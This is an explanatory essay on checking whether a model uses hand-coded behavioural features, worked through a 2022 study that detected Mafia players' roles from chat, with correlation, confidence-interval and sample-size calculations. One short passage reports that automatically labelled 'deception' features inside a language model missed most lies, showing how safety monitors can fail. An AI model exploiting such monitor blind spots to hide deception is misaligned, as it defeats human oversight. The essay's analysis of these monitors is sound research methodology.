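# Testing interpretations of a model against hand-labelled behavioural features

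## What it means to say that a model uses a behaviour

Machine-learning models are used to predict things about people from what they write or say, such as whether a speaker is lying. The output is usually just a number, and people who act on it want to know what in the text produced it. Researchers often answer by naming a behaviour, for example by saying that speakers who accuse others or seem confused get higher scores. Such a behaviour is a behavioural feature if a person can recognise it in a transcript and count it. To test the answer, researchers hand-code the feature, marking each occurrence according to written rules, and check whether the counts correlate with the model's predictions. This method is appealing largely because it requires few resources and no access to the model's internals. What a strong correlation proves depends on what we mean by saying that a model uses a behaviour.

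### Mafia, and why researchers guess roles from chat

The party game Mafia, also known as Werewolf, sets a small informed group against a larger uninformed one. Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero ran it as a text chat in *Putting the Con in Context* (2022). One or two players secretly learn that they are mafiosi, and the rest are bystanders. The mafiosi know one another, while bystanders know only their own roles. At night the mafiosi chat privately for a minute and choose a player to eliminate. During the day the remaining players learn who was eliminated, talk for two and a half minutes, vote to eliminate one more player and then learn that player's role. The bystanders win if they remove every mafioso, and the mafiosi win once there are as many of them as bystanders. The mafiosi therefore try to talk like bystanders during the day.

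Deception is hard to study outside a game because nobody can be sure who was deceiving whom. Checking whether statements are true does not help much because, as Ibraheem and colleagues point out, deceivers can say true things and honest people can say false ones, so deceptive intent belongs to the speaker rather than the sentence. The game Mafia assigns players their intent along with their role, and the experimenter has a record of both. The same problem is acute for AI systems. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that testing a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which they currently lack.

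The chat does carry some information about roles. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), Kao, Vats and Davis gave the language model GPT-4-Turbo 87 transcripts without the players' roles and had it name the two mafiosi. They made the transcripts by cutting off 28 human games at successive days. The model got at least one name right 58.62% of the time, compared with 40.29% for random guessing. The researchers concluded that some cues must separate the roles, and left identifying them to future work.

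### Three claims about accusing

Suppose that someone suspects accusations, and that a model gives each player a score, the probability that the player is a mafioso. "Accusing matters" could then mean any of the following:

- Mafiosi accuse other players more than bystanders do.
- The model gives higher scores to players who accuse more.
- The model gives higher scores to those players because they accuse.

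Counting accusations and looking up the roles is enough to show whether mafiosi accuse more, without any model. Checking whether the model's scores rise with accusing requires the scores and the accusation counts, but not the true roles. Whether the scores rise because of the accusations depends on how the model would have scored a text without them, which cannot be determined from the counts and scores of the original games.

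An invented model makes the gap visible. It adds 0.05 to a player's score for every message the player sends, whatever the message contains. Five players finish a game:

| Player | Accusations | Messages | Score | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 2 | 0.10 | bystander |
| Ben | 1 | 6 | 0.30 | bystander |
| Cleo | 2 | 4 | 0.20 | bystander |
| Dev | 3 | 10 | 0.50 | mafioso |
| Eva | 4 | 8 | 0.40 | mafioso |

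The model does not use accusations to compute its scores, although scores broadly rise with them. The mafiosi made 3.5 accusations each on average and the bystanders made 1. If Eva's four accusations were replaced with four remarks about the weather, she would still have sent eight messages and would still score 0.40. Talkativeness is a confounder here, because players who send more messages tend to accuse more and also score higher. The model ranks both mafiosi at the top, but ranking them correctly does not make the accusation explanation correct.

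A model can also use a behaviour without its scores showing it. For example, a model might start every player at 0.30, add 0.10 for each accusation and subtract 0.10 for each question. If every player asks as many questions as they make accusations, every score will be 0.30, even though the model responds strongly to accusations.

### The correlation coefficient

"Broadly climb" is vague, and the usual way to put a number on it is Pearson's correlation coefficient, *r*. For accusation counts $x_i$ and scores $y_i$, with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$,

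$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

In the table, the mean count is 2 and the mean score is 0.30. Ana is 2 below the mean count of accusations and 0.20 below the mean score, which adds (−2) × (−0.20) = 0.40 to the top of the fraction. Ben and Cleo each match one of the two means, so they add nothing. Dev and Eva add 0.20 each, which brings the total to 0.80. The squared deviations add up to 10 for the counts and 0.10 for the scores, so the bottom of the fraction is √(10 × 0.10) = 1, and *r* = 0.80.

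The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, as messages and scores do in this table, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and 0 when there is no straight-line trend. It also works for roles if we code a mafioso as 1 and a bystander as 0, and accusations then correlate with role at 0.87. Swapping the two columns leaves *r* unchanged, so we cannot tell from it which one drives the other, or whether either does.

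Psychologists who study human lie detection have long distinguished a cue's correlation with lying from its correlation with the judge's belief that the speaker is lying. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) pools decades of experiments using the psychologist Egon Brunswik's "lens model", in which the first correlation is the cue's *validity* and the second is its *utilization*. The amount of detail in a statement has a validity of −.20 and a utilization of −.37, so liars give somewhat less detail, and a lack of detail correlates more strongly with judges' suspicion than with lying. References to other people, perhaps the cue on the paper's list closest to an accusation, have a validity of .09 and a utilization of .24, though the latter figure is based on only three samples. A judge may even use a cue whose validity is zero (Blackhurst, Warmelink and colleagues, *The Brunswik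 Lens Model*, 2024).

Calling a correlation "utilization" overstates what it shows. A speaker who gives few details may also sound hesitant, and the judge may be reacting to the hesitation. Hartwig and Bond have stronger evidence in part of their data, since 56 of their 153 samples of speakers come from experiments in which researchers told people to display or withhold a particular behaviour. Because the researchers set the cue themselves, these experiments come much closer to providing the evidence that a claim about use requires.

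### Use, and explanations that are true of the model

A model *uses* a feature if changing that feature, and nothing else in the text, would change the prediction. This is a causal claim in a sense familiar from the philosophy of science. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the "interventionist" reading of explanation, on which an explanation consists of claims about what would happen if someone altered the state being explained. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) distinguishes the effect of intervening on a concept from mere correlational sensitivity to it, and information the model actually uses from information that exists somewhere in the model.

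Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of the forecast. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will take it for the model's real reasoning, and may be worse off than with no explanation.

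Two of their recommendations apply directly to Mafia. The first is to keep human opinions of an explanation's quality out of any test of faithfulness, because such opinions measure plausibility. The second is to keep the correct answers out too, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. So even if mafiosi do accuse more, that is only weak evidence that a model uses accusing. It gives some reason to suspect so, because training favours whatever predicts the roles, but training would favour message counts for the same reason.

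A convincing explanation from a model does not establish what the model relied on. Kao and colleagues' detector produced written reasons along with its guesses, and in one game these cited the "defensive stance" of a player called Ronny and red flags "typical of mafia behavior". Ronny was a bystander, so the guess was wrong. The explanation could still be faithful, since the model may have gone wrong by relying on exactly what it listed. It may also have relied on something else entirely, and the wording gives no way to tell. Kao and colleagues take the phrase about typical mafia behaviour to imply that the model was drawing on what it had learned about the game in training, but the text alone cannot support that inference. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats the measurement of faithfulness as an open problem because nobody observes the decision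 process directly and the available proxies rest on different assumptions.

People are no better as witnesses to their own judgements. In a survey across 58 countries that *Strong, but Wrong* cites, 64% of participants named averted gaze as a sign of lying, more than named any other cue. Yet Hartwig and Bond found that eye contact correlates at only −.15 with being judged a liar, weaker than most of the 66 cues they examined. (Its correlation with actual lying was .00.)

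Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation simpler than the model will match it everywhere, and suggest asking on which tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. Use comes in degrees too. Deleting an accusation might lower one player's score by 0.30 and leave another's unchanged, so "the model uses accusing" is shorthand for how much accusations affect the score and in which texts.

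### What depends on the answer

Different decisions call for different claims. The US Transportation Security Administration employed thousands of officers to watch airport passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception, such as the way a person swallows, and to send some passengers for extra screening. For that decision, it matters whether the signs are associated with a threat. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017), a review by the US government's audit office, found valid evidence for only 8 of the 36 signs on the agency's list.

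Whether a model uses a behaviour also matters for automated detection. If the message-counting model is applied to a group in which honest people do most of the talking, it will flag the honest people. A team that believes the model responds to accusations has no reason to expect this, and could not give useful advice to someone who wanted to contest a high score.

Safety teams that monitor AI systems face a similar problem when they trust a label. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) examined patterns of activity inside a language model. An automated process had labelled these patterns with phrases such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". The patterns stayed inactive in most examples of plain lying in a social deduction game, so anyone relying on the labels would have missed most of the lies.

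### The steps of a correlation check

For a model that scores players from their chat, the check goes as follows.

1. Propose features. Researchers can take them from theory, from reading transcripts or, as in the 2022 Mafia study, from sentences that the model itself generates.
2. Code them. People read each player's messages and count occurrences according to written rules. The rules have to decide cases: "I bet it's Mandy" is an accusation, but "who thinks it's Mandy?" might or might not be. Coders should not see the scores while they work, or their counts may drift towards them.
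3. Score the players. The model produces a probability for each one, preferably in games that played no part in its training.
4. Compare. With one feature this can be a single *r* across players. With several, the researcher either computes one for each or first combines the counts into one number.

The comparison measures whether scores rise with the feature, but researchers usually want to conclude that the model uses the feature. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists measuring a different quantity from the one the claim is about among the main ways interpretations of AI systems go wrong. For the five players in the table, the comparison gives 0.80 for a feature that the model does not use.

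## The Mafia study: from generated sentences to a table of counts

Ibraheem and colleagues published the Mafia study in July 2022, mainly to test whether a model could identify the mafiosi from their language alone. Near the end of the paper, they use the correlation check to find out what one of their models had learned. They printed every number that went into the last step of the check, so anyone can redo that step by hand.

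### The games and the players

Ibraheem and colleagues recruited 460 English speakers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They paid $2.50 a game, plus $5 an hour for waiting for other players. Each recruit watched a video explaining the rules, passed a quiz on them and received a role and a fake name. The analysis covers 44 games with 421 players. Of these players, 87 were mafiosi, so 43 games must have had two mafiosi and the other game one.

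The players typed 2,162 messages, or about 49 per game, and many of these were just greetings. Mafiosi sent 8.9 messages each on average and bystanders 4.2. (*Investigating the Behavior of Malicious Actors Through the Game of Mafia*, an earlier abstract by Ibraheem, Gates and colleagues (2020), also found that mafiosi speak more, and reported a classifier that told the roles apart with 70.3% accuracy.) Seventy-two players never wrote anything, and 69 of them were bystanders. The researchers left silent players out when they evaluated their models, because anyone can guess that a silent player is a bystander without looking at language.

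The researchers also read the transcripts and described some of the mafia's tactics. Mafiosi know everybody's role, but some claimed to have too little to go on ("It's a little early to tell"). Others cast suspicion on a player they knew to be a bystander, or invented a motive for someone. The tactics seem to have worked, or at least did no harm, since the mafia won about twice as often as the bystanders.

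### How the models turn chat into a score

Forty-four games are too few to train a language model from scratch, so the researchers started with two models already trained on large amounts of general text. Google built BERT to classify and interpret text, and OpenAI built GPT-2 to write it. The researchers trained both further on 39 of the games and used the other five for evaluation. All the models saw only the daytime chat, without the votes.

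The simplest approach, "standard classification", combines everything one player wrote and has BERT estimate the probability that the player is a mafioso. Giving BERT the whole chat, including everyone else's messages, made the results worse. But a message such as "No idea" means little without the question before it, so the researchers designed two other approaches that use the conversation.

In "utterance classification", BERT reads the chat up to and including one message and estimates the probability that a mafioso wrote that message. A player's score is the average of these probabilities over all their messages.

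"Utterance generation" uses GPT-2 and works the other way round. The model learns to write the next message, given the chat so far and the role of the person writing. To score a player, the researchers take each message the player really sent and compute how likely GPT-2 would have been to write it as a mafioso, and how likely as a bystander. Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into a probability:

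$$P(M \mid C) = \frac{P(M)\prod_{i} P(C_i \mid C_{<i}, M)}{P(M)\prod_{i} P(C_i \mid C_{<i}, M) + P(B)\prod_{i} P(C_i \mid C_{<i}, B)}$$

*M* means that the player is a mafioso and *B* that the player is a bystander. *C* is the whole chat, $C_i$ is the player's message number *i*, and $C_{<i}$ is everything anyone wrote before that message. The products run over the player's own messages only. $P(M)$ is the player's probability of being a mafioso before anyone has written anything.

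Suppose a quarter of players are mafiosi, so the odds that a player is one start at 1 to 3. A player sends two messages. GPT-2 assigns the first message twice as high a probability coming from a mafioso as from a bystander, and the second three times as high. The odds become 1 × 2 × 3 to 3, or 2 to 1, so the player scores 0.67. Because the ratios multiply, a player who sends many messages can score much closer to 0 or 1 than one who sends few.

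The formula relies on a simplifying assumption, stated by the researchers, that what other players write is independent of this player's role. In a real game, bystanders who notice something odd about Dev will accuse Dev, and their accusations are evidence about Dev's role. The formula ignores that evidence except where the accusations change how likely Dev's own replies are.

### How well the models did

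The five evaluation games had 49 players, of whom 39 spoke and ten were mafiosi. The researchers sorted the 39 speakers by score, most suspicious first, and checked where the mafiosi ranked.

| Method | Average rank of mafiosi, all games pooled | Average rank within each game | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 19.0 | 3.4 | 0.62 |
| Standard classification (BERT) | 17.9 | 3.0 | 0.69 |
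| Utterance classification (BERT) | 14.5 | 1.8 | 0.74 |
| Utterance generation (GPT-2) | 11.4 | 2.0 | 0.74 |

The ranks appear to start at 0, because 39 players numbered from 0 to 38 have an average rank of exactly 19. A perfect model would rank the ten mafiosi 0 to 9, for an average of 4.5. GPT-2's average of 11.4 is slightly more than halfway from random guessing (19) to a perfect score (4.5).

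An accuracy of 0.74 is no better than calling every player a bystander, which also gets 29 of the 39 labels right. To compute the accuracies, the researchers labelled each method's ten highest-scoring players as mafiosi and everyone else as bystanders. At an accuracy of 0.74, five of those ten were mafiosi. Standard classification found four and scored 0.69, so the difference is one mafioso.

If we shuffle the 39 players at random, five or more mafiosi land in the top ten about 6% of the time. The average rank uses more of the information in the scores and is stronger evidence for GPT-2, since 11.4 is about 2.4 standard deviations below the average under shuffling. Both calculations ignore that the players share games. I would be cautious about both numbers, because there are only five games and the study mentions no other games kept back for a final test. Still, GPT-2 seems to have learned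 something.

Ibraheem and colleagues similarly conclude from the ranks that the chat contains information about roles, and from the accuracies that it does not contain enough for these models to determine roles reliably. They note that always answering "bystander" would be the best strategy for guessing each player's role separately. They still prefer the two models that use the conversation, because bystanders need to choose one player to vote out, and a good ranking helps with that even if the labels are poor.

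### Detectors since 2022

Researchers today are more likely to detect roles by giving the transcript to a large general-purpose language model. In 2024 Yoo and Kim, in *Finding deceivers in social context with large language models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 partial transcripts from the same collection and asked it to name two mafiosi. (They count up to 12 players in a game, although the 2022 paper gives 10 as the maximum.) GPT-4 got at least one name right in 81% of 31 samples. Utterance classification with BERT, which Yoo and Kim retrained and adapted to partial games, did so in 56%, and random guessing in 33%. These transcripts included the votes, and without them GPT-4's score fell to 65%. GPT-4 named both mafiosi in only 19% of samples, and Kao and colleagues report 13% for their own GPT-4-Turbo detector on human games.

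*CSP4SDG* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model only to translate the chat and events of the same 44 games into logical constraints. A separate program then worked out which assignments of roles best fitted those constraints. In games where no bystander lied about their role, the program's best guess gave 90% of players the right role when it used only hard facts, such as the roles of eliminated players. This fell to 76% when it also weighed the players' suspicions of one another. Accusations in these games are apparently not a very good guide to the roles of the accused, though they may still be informative about the accuser.

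Other groups train models for the task or have them play the games. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) rewarded open models for inferring hidden roles correctly. Qwen2.5-7B's score for identifying the werewolves from a transcript rose from about 0.46 to 0.65. In *SocialGym* (2026), AI models play the games. When GPT-5-mini played on the village side, 77% of its votes were for a werewolf, compared with 39% for random votes. The 77% includes votes by the Seer, a villager who can privately learn other players' roles.

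Names and votes are less convenient for a correlation check than the probabilities from the 2022 models, but researchers can ask for probabilities instead, as Xu and colleagues did.

### Four features from a few generated lines

Unlike the two BERT models, the trained GPT-2 model can write the next message when given some chat and a role. Ibraheem and colleagues used this ability to look for features, and they print eight of the lines it wrote, one as a mafioso and one as a bystander for each of four openings.

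After "lets kill P1", GPT-2 wrote "sorry P1 :(" as a mafioso and "hello all" as a bystander. When asked who thinks P3 is mafia, it wrote "No i'm a bystander" as a mafioso and "No idea" as a bystander. After "That sounds suspicious", it wrote "P6 is mafia" as a mafioso and "Why yall want to eliminate me?" as a bystander. After some greetings, it wrote "Who is the mob person?" as a mafioso and "hello" as a bystander.

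From examples like these, the researchers proposed four features that the model might be using to tell the roles apart:

1. referring to other players,
2. expressing confusion,
3. referring to other players for elimination purposes,
4. asking for suggestions on who to eliminate.

It is easy to guess where each sentence came from. "P6 is mafia" names a player for elimination, "No idea" expresses confusion, and "Who is the mob person?" asks for a suggestion.

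Looking for features this way has an advantage over reading human transcripts, because GPT-2 generates messages from the same probabilities used to calculate a player's score. If it generates accusations more often as a mafioso than as a bystander, an accusation in a real game will generally raise that player's score. A BERT classifier doesn't generate text to read, so the researcher has to start by guessing which features matter.

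Each printed line is a single sample. GPT-2 generated "hello all" in the role of a bystander, but it might have been just as likely to generate it in the role of a mafioso, in which case the line reveals nothing about how the model separates the roles. One could check a line such as "P6 is mafia" by using GPT-2 to compute its probability after the same opening under each role, then dividing one probability by the other. That ratio is what the line would contribute to a player's score. Ibraheem and colleagues report no such ratios, so we do not know whether the two roles differ much on the lines they print.

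Readers who know Mafia will notice accusations and confusion, because those matter in the game. They are less likely to notice that one role's lines are slightly longer or have more typing errors, though a model could use either difference.

Researchers can now do this on a larger scale. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a language model receives two sets of texts, each from a different model, and describes in at most 100 words how their content differs. Each description then becomes a hypothesis to test on texts not used to produce it. A language model receives the hypothesis and one of these new texts, without being told which model wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how likely the text is to have come from a specified one of the two models. If the hypothesis is accurate, texts from that model will tend to score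 higher. A statistical correction accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, since some will seem to work by chance.

This method could also be applied to one model writing in two roles. Generating a few thousand lines from GPT-2 as a mafioso and as a bystander would take little compute, and a feature that failed to distinguish the two roles in new lines could be dropped before anyone counted it by hand. A feature that passed would still only describe how GPT-2 writes. It might not account for the scores of human players, who may seldom do what GPT-2 does.

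### Counting the features in six games

To find out whether the model captures the features, Ibraheem and colleagues hand-labelled five of the training games and one of the validation games. They counted how often each player showed each of the four behaviours over the whole game, then averaged the counts by role for the five training games.

| | Feature 1: refers to players | Feature 2: confusion | Feature 3: refers to players for elimination | Feature 4: asks who to eliminate |
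|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafiosi | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.30 | 0.40 |
| Bystanders | 1.06 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

The mafiosi referred to other players about twice as often as the bystanders did, both overall and for elimination purposes. They asked for suggestions four times as often and never expressed confusion. All four differences are in the direction expected from the generated lines.

These counts are small, though. Five games with two mafiosi each have ten mafiosi in total, so an average of 0.40 means only four requests for suggestions. Two more or two fewer would change the comparison a good deal.

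The zero for confusion also depends on what counts as confusion. When the researchers read the transcripts themselves, they found mafiosi who claimed not to know enough, with lines such as "It's a shot in the dark". A coder could reasonably mark that as confusion or as a comment on strategy. The paper describes each feature in a few words and gives no further rules, so a second team might not get the same counts.

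### A distance that turns out to be a weighted count

To combine the four counts into one number, the researchers asked whether a player's counts lie closer to the mafioso averages or to the bystander averages. Call the player's four counts *u*, the mafioso averages $v_1$ and the bystander averages $v_2$. The measure is

$$D(u) = \lVert u - v_1 \rVert^2 - \lVert u - v_2 \rVert^2$$

which is the squared distance to the average mafioso minus the squared distance to the average bystander. A squared distance here is what one would expect: subtract the averages from the counts feature by feature, square the four differences and add them up. A negative *D* means that the player is closer to the mafiosi.

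This looks more complicated than it is. Take Feature 1 alone, and write $F_1$ for a player's count. Its part of *D* is

$$(F_1 - 2.00)^2 - (F_1 - 1.06)^2 = 2.88 - 1.88\,F_1$$

because the two squares of $F_1$ cancel. The same thing happens with the other features, and adding up the four parts gives

$$D(u) \approx 4.22 - 1.88\,F_1 + 0.54\,F_2 - 1.30\,F_3 - 0.60\,F_4$$

So *D* is a weighted count. Each reference to another player lowers it by 1.88, each expression of confusion raises it by 0.54, and so on. Each weight is the difference between that feature's averages in the two rows, multiplied by −2.

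Writing it out this way shows more clearly than the distance formula that accusations count twice. Anyone who refers to a player for elimination purposes has also referred to a player, so "I bet it's Mandy" adds one to Feature 1 and one to Feature 3. It lowers *D* by 1.88 + 1.30 = 3.18, while a friendly "Hi Mandy" lowers it by 1.88. The extra weight is a by-product of the overlap between the two features, though there may be good reasons to give accusations more weight. Two accusations in a whole game, with no other counted behaviour, bring a player to −2.14, which is on the mafioso side.

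The weights also reflect how common a behaviour is. Mafiosi asked for suggestions (Feature 4) four times as often as bystanders, the largest ratio among the features that both roles show. Yet Feature 4 has less than a third of the weight of Feature 1, because requests are so rare that even a fourfold difference amounts to only 0.30 per player. Dividing each feature by its spread before measuring distances, a common practice when features differ in scale, would have corrected for this.

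Finally, the weights all come from what mafiosi and bystanders did in five games, not from GPT-2. *D* is therefore a small, separate role detector, so comparing it with GPT-2's scores means comparing two detectors. They may agree because GPT-2 uses the four features, but they will also tend to agree if both are somewhat good at detecting roles.

### The ten players

The last step applies *D* to the ten players of the hand-labelled validation game, sorted by the probability GPT-2 gave them. F1 to F4 are the counts of the four features.

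| Player | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | *D*(*u*) | Prediction | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −5.9 | 0.98 | bystander |
| P1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2.1 | 0.93 | mafioso |
| P2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | −11.7 | 0.78 | mafioso |
| P3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2.1 | 0.63 | bystander |
| P4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −4.1 | 0.47 | bystander |
| P5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −4.0 | 0.43 | bystander |
| P6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.42 | bystander |
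| P7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.40 | bystander |
| P8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.00 | bystander |
| P9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.00 | bystander |

P8 and P9 never spoke. GPT-2 had nothing of theirs to score, and the researchers set both predictions to 0 by rule.

The weighted count reproduces the whole *D* column. For example, it gives 4.22 − 7.52 + 1.08 − 1.30 − 0.60 = −4.12 for P4.

Ibraheem and colleagues observe that players whom the model ranks higher have negative values of *D* with larger magnitudes, and they explain the model's mistake about P0 by saying that this bystander acted like a mafioso. They give no correlation coefficient, so the reader has to see the pattern in the table. (The coefficient for all ten players works out at about −0.73, negative because a low *D* means mafia-like.)

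The six players with the highest predictions all have a negative *D*, and the other four have a positive one. But I cannot find much of an order among the top six. P2 has by far the most mafia-like counts but only the third-highest prediction. P4 and P5 look more like mafiosi than P1 does, but their predictions are about half of P1's.

Only P4 expressed confusion or asked for a suggestion, and dropping these two of the four features from *D* leaves the players in the same order. In effect, the table compares the predictions with how often people named other players. They did so 21 times in this game, 15 of them for elimination purposes.

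The counts cannot explain some of the predictions. P1 and P3 have identical counts, but GPT-2 gave one 0.93 and the other 0.63. P5 named three players and P6 named nobody, so they are more than eight points apart on *D*, but their predictions are 0.43 and 0.42.

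## How much one labelled game can show

The evidence that GPT-2 uses these features comes from one game with ten players, in which players who named others more often tended to get higher scores. Whether the same would happen in another game depends on how much a sample this small can vary by chance. Ibraheem and colleagues report no correlation coefficient or margin of error, so the Mafia results below are new calculations from their published numbers.

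### The correlation with and without the silent players

For all ten players, *D* averages −1.63 and the prediction averages 0.504. Multiplying each player's two deviations from these averages and adding up the products gives −11.45. The squared deviations add up to 240.7 for *D* and 1.033 for the predictions, so

$$r = \frac{-11.45}{\sqrt{240.7 \times 1.033}} \approx -0.73$$

A coefficient of this size would count as strong in most fields that study people.

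The two silent players, P8 and P9, have predictions of 0 by the researchers' rule, and counts of 0 because a player who says nothing cannot accuse anyone. Both values would still be 0 if GPT-2 had learned to look only at spelling. These players therefore add to the correlation without providing any evidence about the model, and the researchers had already left silent players out when they measured accuracy.

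For the eight players who spoke, *D* averages −3.09 and the prediction averages 0.63.

| Player | *D* | Prediction | *D* minus average | Prediction minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | −5.9 | 0.98 | −2.81 | 0.35 | −0.98 |
| P1 | −2.1 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| P2 | −11.7 | 0.78 | −8.61 | 0.15 | −1.29 |
| P3 | −2.1 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| P4 | −4.1 | 0.47 | −1.01 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
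| P5 | −4.0 | 0.43 | −0.91 | −0.20 | 0.18 |
| P6 | 4.2 | 0.42 | 7.29 | −0.21 | −1.53 |
| P7 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 4.09 | −0.23 | −0.94 |

The unrounded products add up to −4.11 and the squared deviations to 155.7 and 0.398, so *r* is −0.52. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear fit to the other accounts for. Leaving out the silent players cuts that share from 53% to 27%.

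### An interval around the correlation

The true correlation here is the *r* we would get if we labelled thousands of games like this one and calculated it for all the players who spoke. Eight players give an estimate of it, and a confidence interval shows how far off that estimate may be. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples.

The statistician Ronald Fisher found a convenient way to calculate one. Since *r* cannot go past 1 or −1, estimates near either end pile up on one side, and a plain "plus or minus" would be misleading. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale:

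$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

On the new scale the estimates spread out almost evenly around the true value, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for *n* players. For the eight speakers, *r* = −0.52 becomes *z* = −0.58, and the standard error is 1/√5, or 0.447. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives −1.46 to 0.30, which converts back to an interval for *r* from −0.90 to +0.29.

| | *r* | 95% interval | *p* |
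|---|---|---|---|
| All ten players | −0.73 | −0.93 to −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Eight who spoke | −0.52 | −0.90 to +0.29 | 0.19 |

The *p*-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the true correlation were zero. Researchers usually call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05. By that standard, the correlation is significant only when the two silent players are included.

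The interval runs from −0.90 to +0.29, so the data from these eight players fit either a very strong negative relationship between the features and the scores or no relationship. The result therefore does not show that the two are unrelated.

The interval is probably also too narrow. According to *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients*, Fisher's formula assumes that the pairs of measurements are independent and together follow a bell-shaped distribution. Here all the players took part in one conversation, the predictions must lie between 0 and 1, and P2's *D* is far from everyone else's.

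Correlating the players' ranks on each measure reduces P2's influence. The rank correlation for the eight speakers is −0.65, with a *p* of about 0.08, which is more favourable to the study but still inconclusive.

### What single players carry

With only eight points, a single one can change the correlation considerably. Removing P6, who spoke but never named anybody, weakens it from −0.52 to −0.41. Removing P1, a mafioso whom GPT-2 rated highly despite modest counts, strengthens it to −0.66. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* advises reviewers to be wary of correlations reported without a scatterplot. Ibraheem and colleagues print every player's numbers, which serves the same purpose as a scatterplot.

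P1 and P3 have identical counts, but their predictions differ by 0.30, about half the range among the speakers (0.40 to 0.98). No formula that uses only these four counts could reproduce both predictions. Swapping the two predictions would also leave *r* unchanged, even though P1 is a mafioso and P3 is a bystander.

Correlating each feature separately with the predictions of the eight speakers shows why it matters that only P4 expressed confusion or asked for suggestions.

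| Feature | Direction expected from the training games | Correlation with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refers to players | positive | +0.46 |
| 2. Confusion | negative | −0.27 |
| 3. Refers to players for elimination | positive | +0.52 |
| 4. Asks who to eliminate | positive | −0.27 |

Features 2 and 4 have the same coefficient because P4 produced all the variation in both. Each −0.27 reflects only that P4's prediction, 0.47, was below the average of 0.63. This happens to agree with the training games for confusion but not for requests, and neither coefficient is useful as evidence. Feature 3 alone does as well as *D*, so the game gives no reason to think the other three features add anything.

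### Mafiosi who never express confusion

The averages that define *D* come from five training games, and one pair of averages suggests that mafiosi never express confusion: they did so 0.00 times each, compared with 0.27 times for bystanders. The five games had about ten mafiosi, who at the bystanders' rate would have expressed confusion 2.7 times in total on average. If expressions of confusion happen independently at a steady rate, the probability of seeing none is then $e^{-2.7}$, or about 7%.

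So the zero is mildly surprising if the roles do not differ, and no more than that. Two complications weaken it further.

The first is that the same player may express confusion more than once, as P4 did twice. If every confused player did so twice, the expected number of confused mafiosi would fall to 1.35, and the probability of seeing none would rise to 26%.

The bystanders' rate is also only an estimate. Five typical games have about 38 bystanders, who would have produced about ten expressions of confusion. If ten expressions were spread at random among all 48 players, there would be about a 10% chance that none came from the ten mafiosi.

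The data would also fit a confusion rate among mafiosi as high as 0.30, slightly above the bystanders' rate. At that rate, ten mafiosi would still show no confusion 5% of the time.

The usual formula for error bars also fails when the result is zero. For a proportion *p* in a sample of *n*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 0 when *p* is 0. Taken literally, this would make us certain that mafiosi never express confusion. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out the same fault in small tests of language models, where a model may well get every question right or every question wrong. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. For none out of ten, the Wilson interval is 0 to 28%, so a quarter of all mafiosi might still express confusion at some point in a game.

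This uncertainty also affects *D*. If one of the ten mafiosi had expressed confusion once, that feature's weight would have fallen from +0.54 to +0.34. Three such expressions would have made the weight slightly negative, so confusion would have counted as weak evidence for being a mafioso.

### How many players would be enough

Statistical power is the probability that a study of a given size will get a significant result if the true correlation has a given strength. Researchers often aim for 80%. The number of players they need then follows from Fisher's transformation:

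$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{z}\right)^2 + 3$$

Here *z* is the transformed true correlation. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% target.

| True correlation (either sign) | Independent players needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 194 |
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.4 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 30 |
| 0.85 | 8 |

Other fields use the same arithmetic. *Unbiased distance correlation with sample-size-aware confidence bounds for comparative omics network analysis* gives the figure of 194 for biological data. A hearing study, *Multimodal Physiological Responses During Sentence Recognition at Individualized Speech-in-Noise Thresholds*, gives the next three figures. It also reports that some of its comparisons, which included only 12 people, could reliably detect only correlations of 0.73 or stronger.

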